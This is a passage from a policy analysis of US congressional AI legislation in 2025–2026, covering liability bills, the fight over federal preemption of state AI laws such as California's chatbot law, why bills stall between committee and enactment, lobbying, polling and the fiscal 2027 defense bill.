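| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Introduced September 29, 2025 |
| Immunity for AI used by professionals | Lummis (R) | Introduced June 2025 |
| Liability for hacking by AI agents | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
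| Ban on forced arbitration for minors harmed online | Hawley (R), Durbin (D) | Introduced November 16, 2026 |
| Suits over child sexual exploitation | Hawley (R), Durbin (D) | In manager's amendment to Senate NDAA, November 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and as of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as "introduced". The committee has approved the GUARD Act, but that bill leaves enforcement to government lawyers, while the AI LEAD Act would let any injured person sue any AI developer.

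Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner if the bill returns in 2027. He may find one easily. After the November elections, Democrats were preparing their own bills on AI companies' liability for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

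## Whether federal law should override state law

Many of the bills described so far, including the KIDS Act, the GUARD Act and the People-First Chatbot Act, would leave stricter state laws in place. Large technology companies and the White House instead want Congress to replace many state AI laws with one national rule. Because states have written most of the existing rules aimed specifically at AI, a federal bill that displaced those rules could take away more consumer protection than it added.

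### How a preemption clause works

When a company cannot obey both a federal and a state law, the federal law prevails. Congress can go further by adding a preemption clause, which displaces certain state laws even where a company could obey both. The effect of a clause depends on four things:

- its scope, which might be every state law about AI, only laws about how companies build models, or only laws on one subject;
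- its exceptions, which usually protect general laws, such as a fraud statute that applies equally to a chatbot company and a used-car dealer;
- its duration, which may be permanent or a fixed number of years;
- what, if anything, replaces the state rules.

A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling also overrides stricter ones. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their rules without setting federal rules to replace them.

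If a temporary clause forbids states only to enforce AI laws, they can still pass laws that will apply once it expires. If it also forbids them to adopt such laws, they have to wait until it expires to pass them.

Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even when it has no preemption clause. The FTC relies on that doctrine in its draft statement on AI accuracy. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the draft describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The FTC would have to persuade a court that such a conflict exists, which may be difficult because section 5 of the FTC Act has operated alongside state consumer laws for decades.

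### California's chatbot law under each version

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for keeping the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

If the company knows that the brother is a minor, it must also remind him at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that he should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing him sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

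A moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have suspended all of these protections for ten years. The siblings could probably still have sued for ordinary negligence, because the moratorium exempted many general laws, but California could not have required the company to refer them to a crisis service.

If Congress enacted the SAFE BOTs Act, the House's chatbot bill, as a ceiling, the brother would get its notices, hotline details and suggested breaks but lose the right to sue under California law. His sister would lose California's protections and get nothing in return, because the federal bill covers only users under 17. The House passed the bill as a floor, which would leave both siblings with California's protections. A floor would mainly benefit teenagers in states with no chatbot law.

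| Version | Duration | The 19-year-old | Her 15-year-old brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | 10 years | Loses the crisis procedure and right to sue | Loses these and the rules for minors |
| SAFE BOTs Act as a ceiling (hypothetical) | No end date | Loses the crisis procedure and right to sue | Gets weaker federal rules and loses the right to sue |
| SAFE BOTs Act as a floor | No end date | Keeps California's rules | Keeps California's rules and gains any stronger federal ones |
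| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Probably keeps California's rules | Probably keeps California's rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Keeps nearly all of California's rules | Keeps California's rules |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Full text not released | Should keep California's rules | Should keep California's rules |

### The moratorium that failed twice

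On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category covers much ordinary software, so the ban could have applied to New York City's audits of hiring tools as well as to laws on chatbots. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill because of it, which could have been enough to defeat it.

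Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority if its provisions concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and copied voices, but only if those laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day.

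On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Still, the opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors had objected, as had state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

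House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that they were seeking support for language to override state AI laws. Trump backed them the next day, arguing that China would easily catch up with the United States if companies faced 50 sets of rules. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz called the proposal "a poison pill."

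Quinlan also quoted Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, as saying the measure had nothing to do with defense. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) treated the attempt as a continuation of the summer's failed campaign. The final defense bill passed in December without a preemption clause.

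### The executive order and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one put indirect pressure on states. It required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some money left over from a federal broadband program, Broadband Breakfast reported. Other sections called for the FTC's statement on accuracy and a proposal to Congress.

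The order's exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI limit only what the president's advisers may ask Congress to preempt. They do not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, so California's chatbot law could be exempt from the legislative proposal and still face a federal lawsuit.

Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, argued in December 2025 that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right about the legal effect of the president's order, but a state that depends on broadband funding might still weaken a law to keep the money.

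On March 20, 2026, the administration sent Congress a recommended framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It would bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. EPIC said it offered little protection. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite legal challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

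Without a preemption statute, opponents of state laws have relied largely on the Constitution. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech.

xAI and the Justice Department also went to court over Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. Colorado replaced that law on May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled. The suits may have added pressure, but Colorado businesses had been seeking changes for two years, so the replacement is weak evidence that the federal campaign works. It also left the constitutional arguments untested.

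### The Great American AI Act

The next attempt was bipartisan. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have left in place general laws, injury claims based on court-made law, and rules on the use or deployment of AI, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

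In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits. Those duties would have replaced California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" these laws, though Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The federal version was arguably stronger than the state laws, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

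The draft would have replaced two other California laws with weaker measures. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would override AB 2013 and part of SB 942, which concerns watermarks in AI-made content. Instead of AB 2013's mandatory summaries of training data, the draft offered a pilot program to create a template for describing models, and instead of watermark requirements, it offered federal support for tools that detect AI content. For these two laws, the draft was closer to a moratorium than to a national standard, because neither measure would have given consumers an equivalent right to information.

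The draft text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would also have ended the federal audits after three years unless Congress renewed them, so states would have regained their powers just as the audits lapsed. The deadline gave both sides a reason to negotiate a permanent law, but companies would have had three years of certainty before another fight over the rules.

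Critics disagreed about how many consumer laws the draft would reach. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended narrower preemption and argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written. A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, accused LawAI's Charlie Bullock of overlooking the word "model." It argued that developing AI can mean building any application that uses a model, while developing a model is much narrower. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise concluded that the draft would not affect laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots.

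The reply is persuasive as a reading of the text, because the section's title and findings both refer to model development. But the line between building and deploying a model is not always clear. If a state requires a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, the company might add a filter to the finished product or retrain the model. A company that could comply only by retraining could argue that the law regulates development. The sponsors could have reduced this doubt by expressly protecting safety rules for finished products, regardless of the technical changes those rules require.

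The draft satisfied few people outside Congress. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labor groups also objected.

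### How the FRONTIER Act changed the clause

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents. Unlike the June clause, it has no end date. The sponsors aimed Section 9 at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

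The clause would not override general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, or rules on what state governments buy and use. Trahan's office said these changes answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which then backed the bill. AB 2013 would probably survive to the extent that it informs the public about training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

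*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) leaves some doubt about whether it would override California's SB 53. The sponsors clearly meant to displace SB 53's duties, but a state could argue that those duties are not "new" because California enacted them in 2025. Removing the word "new" from the bill, or listing the affected statutes, would prevent that dispute.

The section on incident reports could also apply to less than catastrophic incidents, because it covers safety incidents involving any AI model, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation," and does not expressly require a risk of mass harm. From July 2027, California's chatbot law will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A company that builds its own model might argue that the FRONTIER Act displaces this duty, at least for adults. The argument is fairly weak, because the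 section's heading refers to frontier AI and the bill protects state rules on deployment. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the clause to incidents that create a catastrophic risk.

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would change the clause to "floor preemption." The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave in place those that protect people more. In the news release, republished by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised the full text later, but she had not released it by November 29.

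Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. That is easy when the two laws differ only in a deadline. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the July bill allows 72 hours, so the federal deadline is more protective. It is harder if a state requires more reports but sets lower fines.

Federal health privacy rules offer one solution. They let states keep laws that are "more stringent," a term the rules define, and the comparison is generally between individual provisions rather than whole statutes. A similar definition in the FRONTIER Act would let California keep a stronger reporting duty even if the state's fines were lower.

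The revision removes much of what attracted some supporters. In a July statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork." The revised bill would set a common minimum, but developers would still have to check whether each state had gone further.

### The case for one national rule

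CCIA has published the largest estimate of the benefits of preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mainly on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed and did not measure. The estimate does not show how much companies spend on compliance.

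Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Companies have to obey only the bills that become law, so the number introduced is a poor measure of the burden on them. The 131 enacted laws are still a lot for a small company to check, but that count does not show how many apply to the same product or conflict with one another.

Better-known estimates come from privacy law. Consultants for California estimated in 2019 that businesses might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's main privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Both figures are forecasts, and privacy laws affect many companies that would have few duties under an AI law.

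Even if every state required the same crisis procedure for chatbots, companies would still have to pay for it. A national rule saves them only the expense of tracking and reconciling differences between state rules, unless it is also weaker than the rules it replaces. Industry estimates seldom show how much of the promised savings comes from uniformity and how much from weaker requirements.

The argument about interstate markets does not depend on these estimates. A company usually trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so a large state's laws can affect products used in the other 49, whose voters have no say in those laws. The problem is most serious for rules on training, because a company cannot easily build a separate model for each state. It is less serious for notices and crisis referrals, which a company can turn on based on a user's location.

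Trump's main argument, competition with China, also applies better to some laws than others. Conflicting rules on testing could delay an advanced model, but requiring companion chatbots to remind users to take breaks would not noticeably slow American research. China itself regulates consumer AI and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Competition with China is therefore a better reason to be cautious about rules that delay model development than to remove consumer protections.

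### The case for state authority

States have acted faster than Congress on chatbots. California legislators introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. Later that month Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, and the Senate had still not voted on it more than a year later.

States can also try different approaches and correct mistakes without affecting the whole country. New York City's law on hiring audits, for example, revealed weaknesses that Congress could avoid. Colorado changed its main AI law before companies had to comply. A federal mistake would be harder to reverse, though a company might reasonably complain about preparing for rules that a state later repeals.

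Supporters of state laws mainly argue that Congress has offered too little in return for overriding them. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection than the June draft. That is true, because the draft mainly addressed catastrophic risks. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most consumer laws in place.

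State enforcement is harder to assess. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over allegedly misleading claims about the accuracy of AI products it sold to hospitals. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest Operations, a student lender accused of using software that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. These cases show that states can act against both companies that sell AI and businesses that use it to make decisions.

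But both states used general consumer or civil rights laws, which most preemption proposals would spare, so the cases do not prove that states need special AI statutes. Passing such a statute also does not guarantee results, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows. The argument for AI statutes is stronger where general law applies only after someone is hurt. For example, California's chatbot law requires a crisis procedure to be in place before a user asks about suicide, which an ordinary fraud statute does not require.

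States continue to legislate. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, warning of fragmented regulation. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it. Each new state law strengthens companies' argument for uniform rules while adding to the laws that state officials want to protect from federal override.

The evidence supports overriding some kinds of state law but not others. A national rule makes the most sense for the testing and training of advanced models, provided that Congress replaces the state rules with serious ones of its own. For chatbots, prices, loans and insurance, companies can usually adapt a product to the state where they sell it, and there is little evidence that differing rules impose high costs. Federal minimum standards would protect people in states that have not passed laws and leave stronger state laws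 in place.

### How the dispute delays other bills

The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided this dispute by not overriding state law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which stalled in 2022 after a committee approved it almost unanimously, would have displaced many state privacy laws. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. Both bills had broad support, so disagreement over whether to override state law can stop a bill whose other terms are popular.

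The same issue complicated the House negotiations over the KIDS Act and led to the White House's offer in June to support online safety bills in exchange for preemption. Supporters of preemption see attaching it to child safety as sensible bargaining because it gives reluctant members something they want, but it leaves sponsors of a widely supported child safety bill facing a much harder vote on the combined package.

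Democrats also have less reason to compromise now that they expect to control both chambers from January. Supporters of preemption would lose something to trade if a narrow consumer bill passed on its own. Each side can therefore prefer delay even when it likes the bill.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The dispute over preemption cannot explain every delay, since the DEFIANCE Act stalled for other reasons and most of the scam bills have provoked no similar dispute.

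Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, even a president who favors preemption needs some votes from the other party to get it. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), an article by a writer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, made a similar point about the June draft. Trahan's November revision may make that compromise easier for Democrats, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they sought. Trahan's office published praise for the July bill from nine organizations. CCIA was not among them, and a floor gives it less reason to join them.

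## Why bills stall between committee and enactment

Most bills on any subject fail, so a low success rate alone does not show that Congress is especially resistant to AI bills. Looking at where particular bills stalled and who could have advanced them is more useful.

### How many AI bills get through

By about February 2026, members of the 119th Congress had introduced 145 AI bills and only one (about 0.7%) had passed, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. "Passed" presumably means "became law" here, because the DEFIANCE Act had already passed the Senate. In the previous Congress, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and 274 became law, or just under 2%.

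That difference means little, because one more law would have doubled the AI figure and Congress was just past the middle of its term. Counting individual bills also misses proposals that become law as part of larger bills.

The total depends on what counts as an AI bill, which has no official definition. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, for example, includes bills on workforce development, so a high count may include few consumer protections. A narrower count of about 40 prominent bills on consumer harms from AI and closely related online harms looks like this in early December 2026.

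| Furthest stage | Number | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 1 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Passed one chamber | 3 | DEFIANCE Act, KIDS Act, Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act |
| Approved by a committee | 8 | GUARD Act, Kids Online Safety Act, Cruz's CHATBOT Act, Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill on AI toys, NO FAKES Act, STOP CSAM Act, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) |
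| Introduced only | About 30 | Most bills on scams, labels, pricing, audits and lawsuits |

These bills attracted unusual attention, so the table probably overstates how well consumer bills do in general. Several, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, are only partly about AI.

Bills that give companies no new duties advance more easily. The House passed one that directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop AI resources for small businesses. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* described narrow bills of this kind as Congress's most tangible output on AI so far.

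### Who controls the floor

The majority leader largely decides which bills the Senate debates, and the speaker controls the schedule in the House. In September 2026, the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 elections, and the Senate for three (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not expect a vote on AI, citing the tight schedule and other priorities (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

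The GUARD Act has been eligible for a Senate vote since May, so a few crowded weeks cannot explain its delay. If even one senator objected to passing it by unanimous consent, leaders would have to either drop the bill or spend days on it.

Even senators working with the other party have to ask leaders for a vote. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the leaders about a separate bill that would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, arguing that Congress could not delay much longer (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

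House members can pressure their leaders in two ways. They can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, though majority members who sign defy their own leaders. House rules also offer a faster route for bills with at least 290 cosponsors. The prior authorization bill, H.R. 3514, qualified, but the DEFIANCE Act was far short of 290 in July.

### Rival committees and chambers

Committee rivalry is harder to document because members seldom admit to protecting their committees' jurisdiction. The bills offer some indirect evidence because they put different departments in charge of AI safety. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to test advanced models. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Representative Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department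 because it would work "out in the open where the public can see it," Roll Call reported.

Each department answers to different committees, so the choice of agency also affects which members will oversee the law. The GUARD Act and Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act differ in a similar way. Neither has reached the floor, but rivalry between the bills does not fully explain this, because Cruz and Adam Schiff have supported both.

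Bills can stall because the House and Senate disagree. The differences between the House's KIDS Act and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, for example, remain unresolved. H.R. 3514 is short of time. The House passed it with about a month left in the session, so the Senate would have to accept the House text almost immediately or send changes back for another vote.

### Opposition from the president and the speaker

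In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could endanger humanity. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and said the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development.

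Trump and Johnson were responding to warnings about catastrophe, so their remarks are strong evidence that they oppose limits on developing advanced models but weaker evidence that they oppose consumer bills. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the House under Johnson passed the KIDS Act. But a House speaker who believes companies can regulate themselves has little reason to spend scarce floor time on rules for them.

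Some Republicans disagreed with the president's description but did not support stricter laws. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, objected to the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to set rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

### The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz talks

The most promising Senate negotiations on AI in September involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the committee most likely to handle the bill, so the talks are a good test of whether support from leaders is enough to pass a bill.

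In the previous Congress, a committee approved a bill by Thune and Klobuchar on AI innovation and accountability, and aides told Roll Call that their new bill built on it. Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 10 the senators were close to introducing a bill and might do so the following week.

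They had published no text, so the known terms come mainly from aides and a lobbyist. As Rozen described the draft on September 11, it would have covered only the most advanced models and had three main parts:

- Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
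- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

The senators were also considering whether the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would matter because a duty of care is hard to enforce before a disaster if regulators cannot see what a company has done.

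The main disagreement was over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to assess whether the most powerful models could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a weapon. She also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. By mid-September she was not taking part in the talks, but other Democrats on the committee could have followed her lead in a vote.

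Republicans emphasized industry's role in setting any standard. The dispute mattered because whoever runs the tests has a large say in whether the government can block a model. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) predicted a difficult path for the bill but still considered it the most likely route to action in 2026.

On September 15, Thune called the bill the "right approach" but questioned whether it would gain any traction. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the elections. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

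Thune's control of the calendar did not help much because he needed a bill that enough Democrats would support. The talks suggest that leaders can stop a bill more easily than produce one.

Little in the Thune draft concerned ordinary consumers. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act also has a "duty of care", but that bill covers harm to minors from the design of online platforms. A developer could have met the draft's standard while selling a companion chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. As aides described them, the draft's limits on state law would have left most state consumer rules in place.

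Some consumer groups also put catastrophic risks first. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organizations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and a federal floor. They mentioned further rules on children's chatbots only among several other measures that deserved attention.

The talks affected consumer bills mainly by competing for the same committee's time. Child safety and advanced models may both need legislation, but a committee can hold only a limited number of markups. Cruz put child safety first in August, but by September advanced models had moved ahead of it.

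### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta, Google, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other organizations spend millions of dollars each quarter on lobbying while Congress considers AI rules, according to Legis1. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying for 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Companies list the issues they lobby on but report only their total spending. Meta's figure therefore includes lobbying on subjects such as taxes and privacy, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it spent on any one AI bill.

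AI companies and their investors also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. ARI's president, Brad Carson, helps lead that group. Both figures date from early in the campaign, so they do not show what either side had spent by November.

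Spending shows how much a donor cares about an outcome, but not whether the donor got it. Access is slightly better evidence of influence. One of Rozen's sources on the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, so at least one outside interest could argue its case while senators were still choosing the terms, though this does not show that anyone changed the draft as a result.

The best evidence that lobbying influences a bill is a change in its text that someone can trace to a particular lobbyist. The reporting on Google's role in drafting state chatbot laws comes close to this. The evidence from Congress is weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee removed the right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, a change companies would presumably welcome, but that does not prove that they caused it.

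Heavy lobbying can also fail. According to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, the two AI chipmakers pressed the Trump administration to remove or soften limits on chip sales to China in the annual defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that Nvidia's profits might override national security. Despite this lobbying, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include three bills on chip exports in the defense bill, though the companies may still have won concessions in the details.

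The effect of advocates' campaigns is just as hard to assess. ARI advertised against Trahan's June draft, and in November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, as ARI wanted. But Democrats had just won the elections and no longer needed to concede as much, which may explain the change better than the advertisements do.

### What the polls measure

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. It also reports that more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

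The 91% figure shows that few people want no safeguards. It does not show support for any particular bill, because "guardrails" could mean a voluntary code, a warning label or a ban. Someone who supports guardrails in general might still oppose having to show a passport to use a chatbot.

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is stronger evidence of support for regulation because respondents had to accept slower development in exchange. But the question did not cover whether Congress or the states should write the rules, or whether injured people should be able to sue, and those are the issues that divide Congress.

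Public support also matters less if people vote on other issues. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the midterms. That may help persuade members to act, but neither poll measured how many people would change their vote over an AI bill.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The annual defense bill, the NDAA, can carry a proposal past many of these obstacles. Members can put the proposal in either chamber's version, or leaders can add it to the final text that the chambers negotiate. If a committee other than Armed Services has jurisdiction over the subject, leaders customarily ask that committee's senior members for consent, which gives each of them something close to a veto.

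In July, for example, members moved to put three measures on chip exports to China into the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last approval leaders needed was from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Scott did not signal his support until December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

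Leaders may quietly leave a proposal out of a larger bill's final text because it appears in only one chamber's version, because a committee chair objects, or because including it would lose votes for the whole bill. In 2025 the attempt to override state AI laws did not get into the final bill. Both chambers usually vote on the leaders' joint text with little chance to amend it, so a measure left out of that text normally stays out.

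The fiscal 2027 defense bill was less certain to pass than usual. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on July 14 because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later, the House passed its version 216 to 212. The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the package to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass the act.

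*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. On December 4, Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that leaders could release the final package within days.

The only consumer measure with a documented place in the NDAA was Hawley and Dick Durbin's proposal to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. In mid-November it was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's version. If the Senate never adopts that amendment, negotiators will have to add the measure to the final text themselves. Mollenkamp reported that Durbin urged Congress to pass the NDAA "in the closing days" of the session partly because of this measure. As of December 4,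 the measure's place in the final package had not been confirmed.

The chip bills had two advantages over most consumer bills. They concern military competition with China, so they fit a defense bill, and the relevant leaders had agreed on them. Adding the KIDS Act would bring an unresolved dispute over social media into the negotiations. There is no such dispute over the text of the DEFIANCE Act, but House Republican leaders who did not want to give it a separate vote have little reason to include it in a larger bill.

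### What Democratic control will change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They plan to pursue independent testing of advanced AI, stronger consumer protections, clearer liability for companies and rules on data centers, according to EconoTimes, citing Reuters. The report did not identify a specific bill, so it is unclear which consumer protections they would put first.

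Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. On October 7 she published a comprehensive framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That could produce the same competition for time that Cruz faced. The committee could also combine catastrophic risks and consumer protection in one bill, which might attract more supporters, but a dispute over testing advanced models could then delay rules on chatbots or scams.

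Some Democrats want a select committee on AI. Lieu privately urged party leaders to create a bipartisan one if Democrats won the House, Solender reported, and Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has also proposed a select committee. Such a committee could bring together members who now work on separate bills. But select committees often cannot send legislation to the floor, so existing committees might still have to approve its recommendations.

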